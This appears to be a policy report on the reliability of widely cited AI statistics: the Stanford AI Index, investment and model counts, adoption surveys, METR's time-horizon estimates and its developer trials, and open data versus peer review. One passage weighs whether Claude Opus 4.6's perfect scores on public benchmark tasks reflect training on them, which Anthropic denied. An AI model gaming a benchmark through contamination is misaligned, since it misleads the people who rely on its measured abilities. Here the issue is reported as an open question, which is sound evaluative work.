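The last two come from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). That chapter also uses public records, such as witness lists from congressional hearings on AI. The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI prints a source under each chart and thanks seven organisations near the front for providing data.

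### Private investment

Quid tracks more than 8 million companies using two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025), Quid finds AI companies by searching for keywords in company descriptions and websites, and keeps those that raised more than $1.5 million. A firm that advertises AI but barely uses it can therefore get into the data.

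The figures also leave out listed companies' own spending. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $412 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*. Not all of that was for AI, but the total is well above the $285.9 billion that Quid counted for the whole country.

Inflation does explain why the Council of Economic Advisers gives two figures for US private investment in 2024. It took the $109 billion from the Index and the $94 billion from Our World in Data, whose staff convert Quid's figures to 2021 dollars using the US consumer price index, as Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) explains. The edition available when the Council wrote, Our World in Data's *Global total private investment in AI* (2025), uses the same unit. The price index averaged 271.0 in 2021 and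 313.7 in 2024, so the conversion is:

109 × 271.0 / 313.7 ≈ 94

The Council labelled both charts "Billions (USD)" without saying which year's dollars it meant. Our World in Data adjusted the figures for inflation using consumer prices because nobody publishes a price index for AI goods and services. The adjusted figures therefore measure the money's general purchasing power, not how much AI it bought.

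Mixing inflation-adjusted and unadjusted figures would distort the trend. In 2021 dollars, the $285.9 billion for 2025 is about $240 billion. Comparing that with the unadjusted $109 billion for 2024 would show 2.2-fold growth in investment, but investment grew 2.6-fold before adjusting for inflation.

The Council made a bigger mistake in the text. It reports that global corporate investment in AI reached $252 billion in 2024, then writes that "this investment has been concentrated in the U.S.", which had $94 billion. That would be only 37%, but the $252 billion is a broader measure than the $94 billion. Our World in Data's *Corporate investment in artificial intelligence by type* explains that the larger figure adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings to private investment.

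The US share of investment in 2025 depends heavily on which total is used. Digital Applied (2026), a guide to the Index, gives $581.7 billion for corporate investment worldwide and $344.7 billion for private investment. US private investment was 83% of the private total but only 49% of the corporate one. The Council could have made its point more strongly by dividing US private investment by the private total.

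Other collectors get different totals for the United States:

| Collector | What it counts | US total |
|---|---|---|
| Quid, in the AI Index | Private funding of AI companies that raised over $1.5 million | $109 billion in 2024; $285.9 billion in 2025 |
| PitchBook, a data firm | Venture capital for AI startups | $97 billion in 2024 |
| OECD, a body of mostly rich countries | Venture capital for AI companies | About $194 billion in 2025 |

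The PitchBook figure comes from Entrepreneur's *Almost Half of VC Funding Raised Last Year Went to Startups* (2025), and the OECD figure comes from NeuronFeed, a site that tracks AI companies. Quid also counts private equity, which probably explains part of the $92 billion gap between its 2025 figure and the OECD's. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in March 2025, so a difference in whether the databases count that round as venture capital could account for over 40% of the gap.

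CSET has its own investment series, which includes mergers and acquisitions. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), CSET estimates the value of the roughly 40% of deals whose size is undisclosed.

These are all poor measures of the gap between the United States and China. Stanford HAI warns that private investment figures probably understate China's total spending because the Chinese government also invests through "guidance funds". The Council compares $109 billion in the United States with $9 billion in China, a twelvefold lead, but adds that China's public sector was expected to spend about $56 billion on AI in 2025.

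### Notable models

The Index takes its count of notable models from Epoch AI's database. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, using criteria such as whether a model advanced the state of the art, is historically important or is highly cited. Stanford HAI cautions that the list is "not a census". A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries.

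This rule probably lowers China's count, because Epoch's staff are more likely to notice a model with an English technical report and high scores on well-known tests than one launched in Chinese for domestic customers. The count also isn't weighted by size or importance, so EXAONE Path 2.0, a Korean model for analysing tissue samples, counts as much as OpenAI's best general-purpose model.

Stanford HAI has published two sets of counts for 2025. The first is in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the chapter as it originally appeared, and the second is in the corrected full report:

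| | Database as of 12 February 2026 | Database as of 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| All notable models | 95 | 102 |

The three countries gained 17 models between them, but the total rose by only seven, so most of the change probably came from linking countries to models already on the list. In the corrected version, the three countries' counts add up to the total of 102, even though five other places have one model each, so some models must be counted more than once.

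The correction left the ratio of American to Chinese models at about 1.7 to 1, but it changed the trend over time. Stanford HAI writes in the overview of both versions that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024. The first version's chart supported this, with 95 models in 2025 and 98 in 2024, but the corrected chart has 102 for 2025.

Comparing one edition with the next is riskier still. The 2025 edition listed 40 notable models from the United States in 2024 and 15 from China. Epoch then kept adding 2024 models to its database, and on the updated data Stanford HAI reported in April that output had fallen in every major region. An official who compared the 2025 edition's counts with the 2026 edition's would instead conclude that American output had risen by almost half and that China's had more than doubled. The latest year in any edition will tend to be undercounted because citations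 take time to build up and Epoch's staff take time to find models.

### South Korea's complaints

The 2024 edition of the AI Index listed no foundation models (large general-purpose models) from South Korea, although companies such as Naver and LG had built some. Stanford HAI corrected the omission after South Korea's science ministry protested through the country's consulate in San Francisco. The 2025 edition included one Korean model.

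The 2026 edition initially counted five Korean models. The ministry asked Stanford HAI to check again, and on 23 April it announced that the count would rise to eight. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports that five of the eight came from a government programme to develop Korean models. The ministry therefore had an interest in the count as a measure of its own policy.

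On 30 June the South Korean government opened a centre whose work includes collecting data on Korean AI and supplying it to the makers of foreign indices. 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] "韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준*, an article for ZDNet Korea, explains that Korean companies publish their models in such different ways that outsiders struggle to find them all.

The missing models were real, so the complaints made the count more accurate for South Korea. But they may also have made comparisons between countries less fair, because a government without such an office is less likely to notice missing models. A ministry also has an incentive to report models that Epoch missed, but not models that Epoch should have left out.

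### 78% of organisations or 10% of firms

The Council writes that the share of organisations using AI rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024. It then writes that, "In particular", the share of firms using AI to produce goods and services rose from less than 4% to about 10% in September 2025. "In particular" makes the second figure seem like a detail of the first, but the two come from unrelated surveys.

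The Index takes its 78% figure from McKinsey, which asks people in business whether their organisation uses AI in at least one function, such as marketing or IT. The respondents work in many countries, often for large companies. The following year's figure of 88% came from 1,993 respondents, according to stateofai.pages.dev (2026), a site that summarises AI reports.

The 10% is from the US Census Bureau, which surveys American firms every two weeks. Each firm counts once whatever its size, and most American firms are small. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about using AI in "producing goods or services", and many firms would not have counted using a chatbot for emails or accounts. It then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", which is close to McKinsey's wording. The result rose from about 10% to about 18%, according to the Federal Reserve.

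The new wording therefore closes only about 8 points of a gap of nearly 70. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in who answers. In a hypothetical example, 98% of firms are small and 8% of those use AI, while the other 2% are large and 80% of those use it. A survey that counts each firm once would find that about 9% use AI. If half the respondents came from large firms, a survey of the same population would find 44%. In the actual Census data, use is highest among firms with 250 or more employees. People who are interested in AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

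The Census figure is more useful to an official who wants to know how many companies might need training or advice. McKinsey's is better evidence that most large companies have at least started using AI, though it includes companies that use it in only one department. Stanford HAI also reports that companies' use of AI agents is still in single digits in nearly every business function.

The 2026 edition has a similar problem with use by individuals. One of its main findings reports 53% "population adoption" of generative AI, then ranks the United States 24th at 28.3%. The two figures can't be on the same scale, because if only 23 countries are above 28.3%, the world can't be at 53%. The higher figure resembles an American survey from November 2025, in which 50% of adults said they used generative AI outside work. An official could cite the same paragraph to say that either half or just over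 a quarter of Americans use generative AI.

### Citing Stanford for someone else's figure

The Council's footnote for the 78% cites Stanford's Index but not McKinsey, so the figure looks like a university's measurement of the economy. If the footnote also cited McKinsey, readers would know that the figure came from a business survey and could look up who answered it.

The Council also cites the Index for the rise in scores on SWE-bench, a coding test, from 4% in 2023 to 72% in 2024. Stanford's researchers didn't run the test on each model, which matters because independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report", as Gil and Perrault write in their introduction.

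The Council's footnotes name three institutions, but their figures probably all come from one company, Quid. The figures from the Index and Our World in Data use Quid's data. The Council also cites a Federal Reserve note for total US private investment of more than $470 billion between 2013 and 2024. That matches Quid's total in the 2025 Index, so the note very likely uses the same data.

MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026) summarises an official statement in which South Korea's ministry announced third place in Stanford's index, up from fourth. The rank is correct, but it doesn't show that South Korea had only five of the 95 models, up from one a year earlier, or that China had six times as many. The ministry also complained to Stanford about the list, although the list is Epoch's.

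### Other compilations and the case for the Index

The Index's closest rival is the *State of AI Report*, which the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes each autumn. The Council used it for a chart of AI spending by governments and sovereign wealth funds. A note under the chart warns that the list is incomplete and that the totals include spending targets for future years.

The OECD has the advantage of being an official body, and its venture-capital data cover one subject consistently, but readers can answer far fewer questions with them than with the Index. Our World in Data also covers fewer subjects than the Index but explains each series more fully, giving the unit, the processing and the date of the next update beside each chart. It planned to refresh CSET's investment figures after six months.

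No other compilation covers so many subjects in one free document. United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* (2026) describes the Index as "widely considered the most comprehensive, independent snapshot" of AI. Stanford HAI also lets anyone download the data behind the charts. A small ministry without the staff to search a dozen databases can use the Index to get a reasonable overview in a day and find out which organisations to consult for more. Because there is one edition a year, two governments that cite the 2026 Index can usually be sure they are discussing the same evidence. In 2026 Stanford HAI published a Chinese version, the first in another language, and began work on others, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 스탠퍼드대, 'AI 인덱스' 중국어판 첫 발간…"韓 번역 파트너 물색* in ZDNet Korea.

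The April correction weakened that last advantage. Both versions are called the 2026 report, and readers may need to check the date of the Epoch data in a footnote to tell which one they have. Besides the model counts, Stanford HAI corrected its statement that the water used in a year to run OpenAI's GPT-4o might exceed the drinking needs of 12 million people, changing the figure to 1.2 million. On 19 November 2026, nearly seven months after the correction, EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026) still gave South Korea five notable models.

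## What happens when an official document freezes a figure that keeps changing?

The figure of five Korean models that EconoTimes printed is a snapshot. It records a changing value on the day it was copied and stays the same when the producer revises the original. Official papers are especially likely to carry outdated figures because officials take weeks or months to write and clear them, and others may cite them for years.

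### From measurement to citation

The first delay comes from the data's producer. METR tests models irregularly, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on the series, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were still listed as unmeasured in October 2026. Drafting a document and having other offices clear it for release adds a second delay, and copying the figure from one document to another adds a third.

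The Council of Economic Advisers used two snapshots of METR's series side by side in January 2026, one in a chart and one in the sentence that introduces it:

| | Chart of time horizons | "Doubling every 7 months" |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model in the data | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 |
| METR published | 19 December 2025 | 19 March 2025 |
| Council published | 21 January 2026 | 21 January 2026 |
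| Days from newest model to Council's paper | 58 | 331 |

The Council's chart was about as current as an official chart can be, but under METR's trend since 2023, time horizons double every 131 days and so grow by 36% in 58 days. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon first reported at about 14.5 hours, more than twice the highest value on the chart. The chart was therefore out of date a month after publication, which more careful drafting could not have prevented.

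A growth rate usually stays useful longer than a level because it holds until the pace changes. The Council was therefore sensible to quote one, but its rate was nine months older than its chart, probably because staff drew the chart from METR's live data and took the rate from a blog post. METR had no reason to rewrite that post each time it tested a model.

### The doubling time, version by version

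METR's estimates of the doubling time, with one outsider's, run as follows:

| Date | Since 2019 | Recent models only |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, first report | About 7 months | Perhaps 3–5 months since 2024 |
| August 2025, Greenblatt's estimate | About 210 days | 185 days in 2024, 135 days in 2025 |
| January 2026, version 1.0 | 196 days | 165 days since 2023, 109 days since 2024 |
| January 2026, version 1.1 | 196 days | 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024 |
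| October 2026, version 1.1 after a correction | | 129 days since 2023 |
| November 2026, new tasks | | 3.6 months |

The August estimate comes from ryan_greenblatt's 2025 LessWrong post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The October estimate comes from Metavert, and Faisal reported the 3.6-month figure.

METR's long-run average, in the first column, hardly changed and was still about seven months after the revision. The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, almost equals version 1.0's rate for models since 2024. Much of the apparent speed-up from seven months to 3.6 therefore comes from people quoting the recent trend where they used to quote the long one.

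Some of the remaining difference comes from the tasks. For version 1.1, METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The estimates fell for early versions of GPT-4 and rose for most recent models, so the trend line got steeper without any new models. METR called progress since 2023 "20% more rapid" under the new version, but 20% is roughly how much the doubling time shrank. The number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

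The differences between these rates matter because they compound. The last column below starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 17.5 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 43 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | About 100-fold | 54 hours |

The working week that Faisal reported for the best models is closest to the middle row. An official who assumes the horizon doubles every seven months, when it actually doubles every 3.6, will expect a horizon about a third of the real one after a year and about a ninth after two.

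### Was the Council out of date?

The Council published eight days before version 1.1, so it was not at fault for leaving out the new estimates. Its sentence also specifies "for the past 6 years", and the seven-month figure for that period was right both before and after the revision.

The weakness is that readers will take the rate as current, and by January 2026 there was good evidence that it wasn't. METR had raised the possibility of a faster rate in its first report, although only six models supported it. The Council's own chart also suggested faster growth. Grok 4, from July 2025, had a horizon of 109 minutes on version 1.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, from four and a half months later, had a horizon of 289 minutes. That is a 2.7-fold rise, where a seven-month doubling would give 1.6-fold. Two models with such wide intervals prove little, but there was further evidence the day after the Council's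 paper. *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations*, a PulseAugur news digest, reports that METR wrote on 22 January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its first paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

The seven-month figure still appeared in the press after the revision. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (25 February 2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The rate was out of date, and the article applied it to how good AI is rather than to the length of tasks. Newsroom America made the opposite mistake in November, writing that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. It may have meant version 1.1, but a reader would conclude that the pace had barely changed since 2025.

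Officials who used the trend later in 2026 did better. Breeden quoted the recent rate, and the Federal Reserve's staff chose wording loose enough to stay accurate as the figure changes, though that wording is of little use to planners.

### The trial that found a 19% slowdown

METR's other widely quoted result is harder to keep current, because METR replaced the old number with new ones that it doesn't trust. Between February and June 2025, it paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks in projects they already knew well. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for it. This kept developers from saving particular kinds of task for the AI, so a consistent difference in working time should come from the tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog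 post on the update, the developers thought AI had sped them up.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
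| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include no change, and METR considers the data unreliable anyway. By then many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on nine out of ten equally long tasks and 60% on the tenth. If the developer never submits the tenth, the trial finds a saving of 10% when the true saving is 15%.

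Task times also became unreliable because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and that the true effect is larger than its data show. It bases the first belief largely on conversations with participants, whose own estimates had been wrong in the first trial. In its detailed update, METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. In its shorter progress report for the same months, METR writes that the data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration" before adding that the method is "now unreliable". An official who reads only the progress report will be more confident than METR's researchers were.

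*METR's developer productivity research* corrects online posts that treated the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The posts also got the arithmetic wrong, since a developer who needs 18% less time gets 22% more done per hour.

In METR's trial, the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down 16 experienced developers on projects they knew well, and METR has had no reliable estimate since. The Council didn't cite the trial, although the slowdown had been public for six months and was still METR's latest result on productivity. For a paper about AI's economic effects, the trial was arguably more relevant than the figure the Council did cite, and it pointed in the opposite direction.

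Officials now have better evidence on software productivity than either trial. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. It estimates the effects of AI coding tools by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains carried over only partly to firms' software output or employment. With AI agents, the bottleneck was checking the code, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Early adopters may differ from other firms in other ways, a problem that a randomised trial avoids, but this method doesn't depend on finding developers who will work without AI.

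### Ways to limit the damage

The easiest remedy is to give a version and a date, as the Council did for Epoch's model database. The Council also wrote that the United States had 74% of the world's AI compute "as of May 2025", so readers can still see that the figure may be out of date now that Epoch has retired the dataset. But it credits its time-horizon chart to "METR" with no version or date, and reports that 45 percent of companies pay for AI "today", citing a web page without a date. It also gives the unemployment rate for December 2025 with a footnote dated 20 November 2025, before that rate could have been known. Staff had apparently updated the number and left the old footnote.

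A version number alone doesn't identify a METR estimate. When METR fixed a modelling error on 3 March 2026, it kept the label "1.1", but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, according to Metavert. Anyone who copied the first figure in the eleven days before the correction has a withdrawn estimate labelled with a version number METR still uses.

Dating a figure helps only if the old data remain available. METR keeps version 1.0 on its page beside version 1.1, and publishes its analysis code and raw data. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has an archive, ALFRED, where anyone can look up an economic series as it stood on a past date. The Federal Reserve Board publishes the numbers behind the charts in its staff notes, so the version it used remains available even if the producer later changes the data. The Council, by contrast, printed its METR chart without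 the numbers.

Giving a range is also good practice, but the range has to cover the right uncertainty. If the Council had added METR's interval for the long-run doubling time, 162 to 223 days, its sentence would have looked more careful but still excluded the recent doubling times of 109 and 131 days. The Council would have done better to give two doubling times, about seven months on average since 2019 and possibly three to five months since 2024.

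In her January forecast, which she revisited in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra raised the long-run projection to 24 hours because she suspected a faster recent trend, and put a 60% chance on a horizon between about 15 and 40 hours. By November, the best models had reached a horizon at the very top of that range.

A rule needs more than a date beside its figures, because people must obey it after the figures have changed. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", which contains the law's compute threshold. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold between yearly reviews, even though yearly is frequent for legislation. A rule that used a time horizon would therefore do better to refer to METR's current version of the measure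 than to state a number of hours. Training compute grows more slowly, at about fivefold a year, but the department can only recommend a change to the threshold, and the legislature would have to pass it.

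## Can open methods and public data do the work of peer review?

Readers can use dates and version numbers to identify which figure a document copied, but not to learn whether anyone outside the producer has checked it. Journals and conferences ask referees to check whether the design can answer the question, the analysis is right, the claims fit the data, and the work is new. METR is a good test of how far openness can replace this review because it publishes its analysis code, results and a dated list of changes.

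| What referees check | What METR makes public | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The method, the task lengths, and 34 of version 1.1's 228 tasks with solutions | See whether there are enough tasks of each length, but not whether most of them are fair |
| Analysis | Code and results | Rerun it and try other methods |
| Claims | The same code and results | Test how well the data support the trend |
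| Novelty | The papers | Compare them with earlier work |

Novelty matters least to officials, and outsiders can check it without data. For example, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian point out that Lexile, a scale for reading ability, had already tied test scores to a unit people can interpret.

Outsiders can check part of the design. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post by shash42, used METR's published task lengths to argue that the chart rested on very little data. Only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range the best models' time horizons passed through that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model's failures on every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down.

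The replies resembled a referee's report, but were public. A METR employee, speaking personally, tried a different curve and still found exponential growth. Another reader tested shash42's suspicion that human time predicts AI success well only on tasks under a minute. When the reader removed those tasks, the slope hardly changed, but the share of variation that human time explained fell from 83% to 51%. A coauthor of METR's original paper agreed that the small number of tasks was a major limitation, and soon posted METR's January note on how people misread the horizon. Readers also asked for newer data, and about six weeks later METR put the results for versions 1.0 and 1.1 in its public repository.

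### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

METR's software fits a success curve to each AI model's results. Until 3 March 2026 it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the curve's slope, which favoured flatter curves. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a fit from following noise, but here it distorted the estimates. A strong model passes most tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest ones, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore raised strong models' 50% horizons. It tended to lower those of weak models, and it generally lowered 80% horizons.

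Removing the penalty cut METR's estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR announced the change in one line of its change log, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements," without giving the size of the error or the models it affected. Later that month METR's Alexander Barry explained both in a research note. He doesn't say who found the mistake or how, so the correction is not evidence that open code helps catch errors. Outsiders were already working with METR's public repository in December, which suggests that public access didn't expose the mistake quickly. The penalty was still in the model three months after the paper appeared at NeurIPS, so peer review hadn't caught it either.

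Openness did help afterward. The mistake led Barry to look for others, and he published what he found, including results that make METR's method look fragile. In one test he counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this was better than its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve gives a longer horizon. He also found that giving all models the same slope predicted unseen results better than METR's own version did.

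METR reviews its notes less than its research posts. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), one of these notes, begins by warning that notes are "unpolished research updates" and don't necessarily reflect the views of METR as a whole. It describes a pilot in which people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. An official who quoted that figure as "METR's finding" would give it more authority than METR does.

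### Two outside reanalyses

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen, who work in statistics at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve that could bend but never fall. One of their two versions also let each task be harder or easier than its length suggests. To compare methods, they hid a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the hidden results, until they had hidden every family once.

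Both versions scored better than a slightly improved form of METR's method on all twelve measures, although for most individual AI models the gain was too small to rule out chance. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

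This mostly affects older models. The estimates changed most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models the methods give nearly the same results, so the horizons that officials quoted in 2026 would hardly change. A trend that starts in 2023 begins among the models whose estimates changed, so its slope is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their own measure of each model's ability, rescaled but not converted into minutes, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to rank and space the models well, even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

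ErnestScribbler questioned a different assumption, that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a person. The forum post of 29 November 2026 carries the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time:

| Change to METR's analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
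| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

Barry's note also examined the human times, and his correction goes the other way. The longest times in noisy data are likely to be overestimates, because a task can get to the top of the list by luck. METR estimates that allowing for this might cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. If both corrections applied in full and independently, the horizon would be between 23% lower and 10% higher. An official who read only one of the two analyses would think the direction of the error was clear, which the evidence doesn't support.

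Reanalysts also disagree about what METR's data imply for the future. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fits four models that match the past equally well but give strongly diverging forecasts. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI with the success rates of METR's human testers, which usually fall as tasks get longer, and gets a doubling time of 1.9 months where METR's method gives 6.8 for the same period. METR has put little weight on those human success rates because it thinks its pay scheme gave people poor incentives to finish long tasks. A journal editor would have required an answer to this objection before publication, but with open data, an official has to work out which side is right.

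### What outsiders can't see

| Figure | Outsiders can check | Outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | The curve fitting and the trend | 194 private tasks and their scoring; which people timed which tasks |
| Epoch AI's compute estimates | The arithmetic and the stated assumptions | The chips, running time and efficiency inside the company |
| RAND's red-team scores | The averages and the significance test | Whether the experts scored the plans fairly |
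| CSET's count of military AI contracts | How it sorted the public notices | The classified notices |

Because METR keeps most of its tasks private, outsiders must trust that the instructions are clear and the scoring is right. Many of the tasks it changed for version 1.1 had unclear instructions or incorrect scoring, which only people with access could have spotted.

The public tasks can't stand in for the private ones. When Barry left the public ones out, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in the suite are all public. Opus 4.6 scored 100% on three of them, on which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored 0%, 25% and 50%. This could be a sign that Opus 4.6 was trained on the tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's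 simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon estimate. That is plausible, because Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks, but outsiders can't examine Anthropic's training data to confirm it.

The missing data on METR's human testers matter more for policy, because they bear on the growth rate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to test whether more skilled people did the harder tasks. If they did, METR's times for the long tasks are shorter than an average professional's would be, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. This is plausible, since METR says that the contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine learning or cybersecurity. METR could settle the question by publishing an anonymous tester code with each time.

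Outsiders can rerun RAND's significance test using its published scores. To check the scores, they would have to read the attack plans, which RAND couldn't responsibly post online. They also can't repeat the study on the same two AI models, because RAND didn't name them.

Company secrecy limits METR as well as Epoch. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a separate report on whether Anthropic's models speed up its research. Naam's main argument also depends on private company data. He compares horizons that forecasters derive from Epoch's index of AI capabilities with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the derived horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This seriously challenges applying benchmark horizons to real work. But METR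 didn't measure the derived horizons, and the public can't rerun OpenAI's or Google's analysis, so Naam's comparison is harder to check than the chart he criticises.

### RAND's reviewers and Epoch's grades

RAND handles doubtful figures by having experts review a report before release, and readers learn only that the report passed. Epoch instead publishes a confidence grade with each compute estimate to show how far off it might be.

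RAND's reviewers can catch design flaws that no label would fix, and they can read material too dangerous to publish. But they approve only the report, and the publicity around it overstated the result. They also missed the report's incorrect percentage for biological attacks, which any reader could have caught by checking the arithmetic.

Epoch's staff assign their own grades, but later evidence can test them. When developers disclose their training compute, about 90% of the true values should fall inside the ranges Epoch gave. If only 60% do, the grades are too optimistic. Developers rarely disclose these figures, so the test will be slow, and those that do may not be typical. An official can also easily copy "2 × 10^25" for GPT-4 without the word "Speculative", whereas RAND's approval comes with the whole report.

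### What peer review adds, and what it costs

In peer review, an editor chooses the referees, so authors can't pick friendly ones, and authors who ignore a serious objection risk rejection. METR doesn't have to answer critics such as ErnestScribbler. Its staff have often answered critics voluntarily, but they choose which criticisms to address.

Open data are also checked only if someone chooses to check them. METR's chart attracts statisticians because it is famous, but any given entry among the more than 3,700 in Epoch's database may never have been checked by anyone outside Epoch. A peer-reviewed journal sends every paper it publishes to referees, including papers that few people would otherwise choose to check.

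| Check | Who does it | When | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Experts an editor picks | Before publication | An accepted paper |
| RAND's internal review | Experts RAND picks | Before release | A finished report, with thanks to some reviewers |
| Epoch's grades | Epoch's staff | When they enter an estimate | A likely range for each figure |
| METR's open data | Anyone who is interested | At any time after release | Code, results and scattered critiques |

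The main argument against waiting for peer review is the delay. METR's paper took nine months to go from preprint to conference, and by the end of 2025 the longest time horizon in its refereed results was only about a fifth of the longest measured. The delay would have been a bigger problem for Version 1.1, because METR warned 99 days after releasing it that the version couldn't measure the best models reliably. A nine-month review would have ended more than five months after that warning.

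Peer review also seems to have changed little in METR's paper. The seven-month doubling time stayed the same, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) was already using the version of the paper's title that includes "Software" five months before the conference. METR published its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, on its own website, with robustness checks and an appendix on how it estimated the difficulty of its new tasks.

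Publishing directly also lets METR report results that a journal might turn down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR's second trial with software developers had produced unreliable data. An official about to quote the first trial needs to know this, but few referees would welcome it as a paper's main finding.

Other researchers can also try an open method on new material, which referees don't do. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's approach to a collection of maths problems and found it "useful and robust" for describing results. But the resulting horizons depended on the choice of human baseline and the type of problem, so they were not a universal measure of a model's ability.

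A government could get a referee's access without a journal's delay by paying for its own check. An agency could sign a confidentiality agreement with METR, pick 30 private tasks at random and hire new people to time each one once. Barry estimates that four out of five single attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. Errors of that size would mostly cancel when averaged over 30 tasks, so the agency could detect a systematic error of more than about 40% in METR's human times. It would easily detect ErnestScribbler's worst case, a factor of 2.3. If the tasks averaged four hours and the agency paid $150 an hour, as METR did in its first developer trial, the work would cost about $18,000 before allowing for failed attempts.

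## Who pays these organisations, and does it affect their figures?

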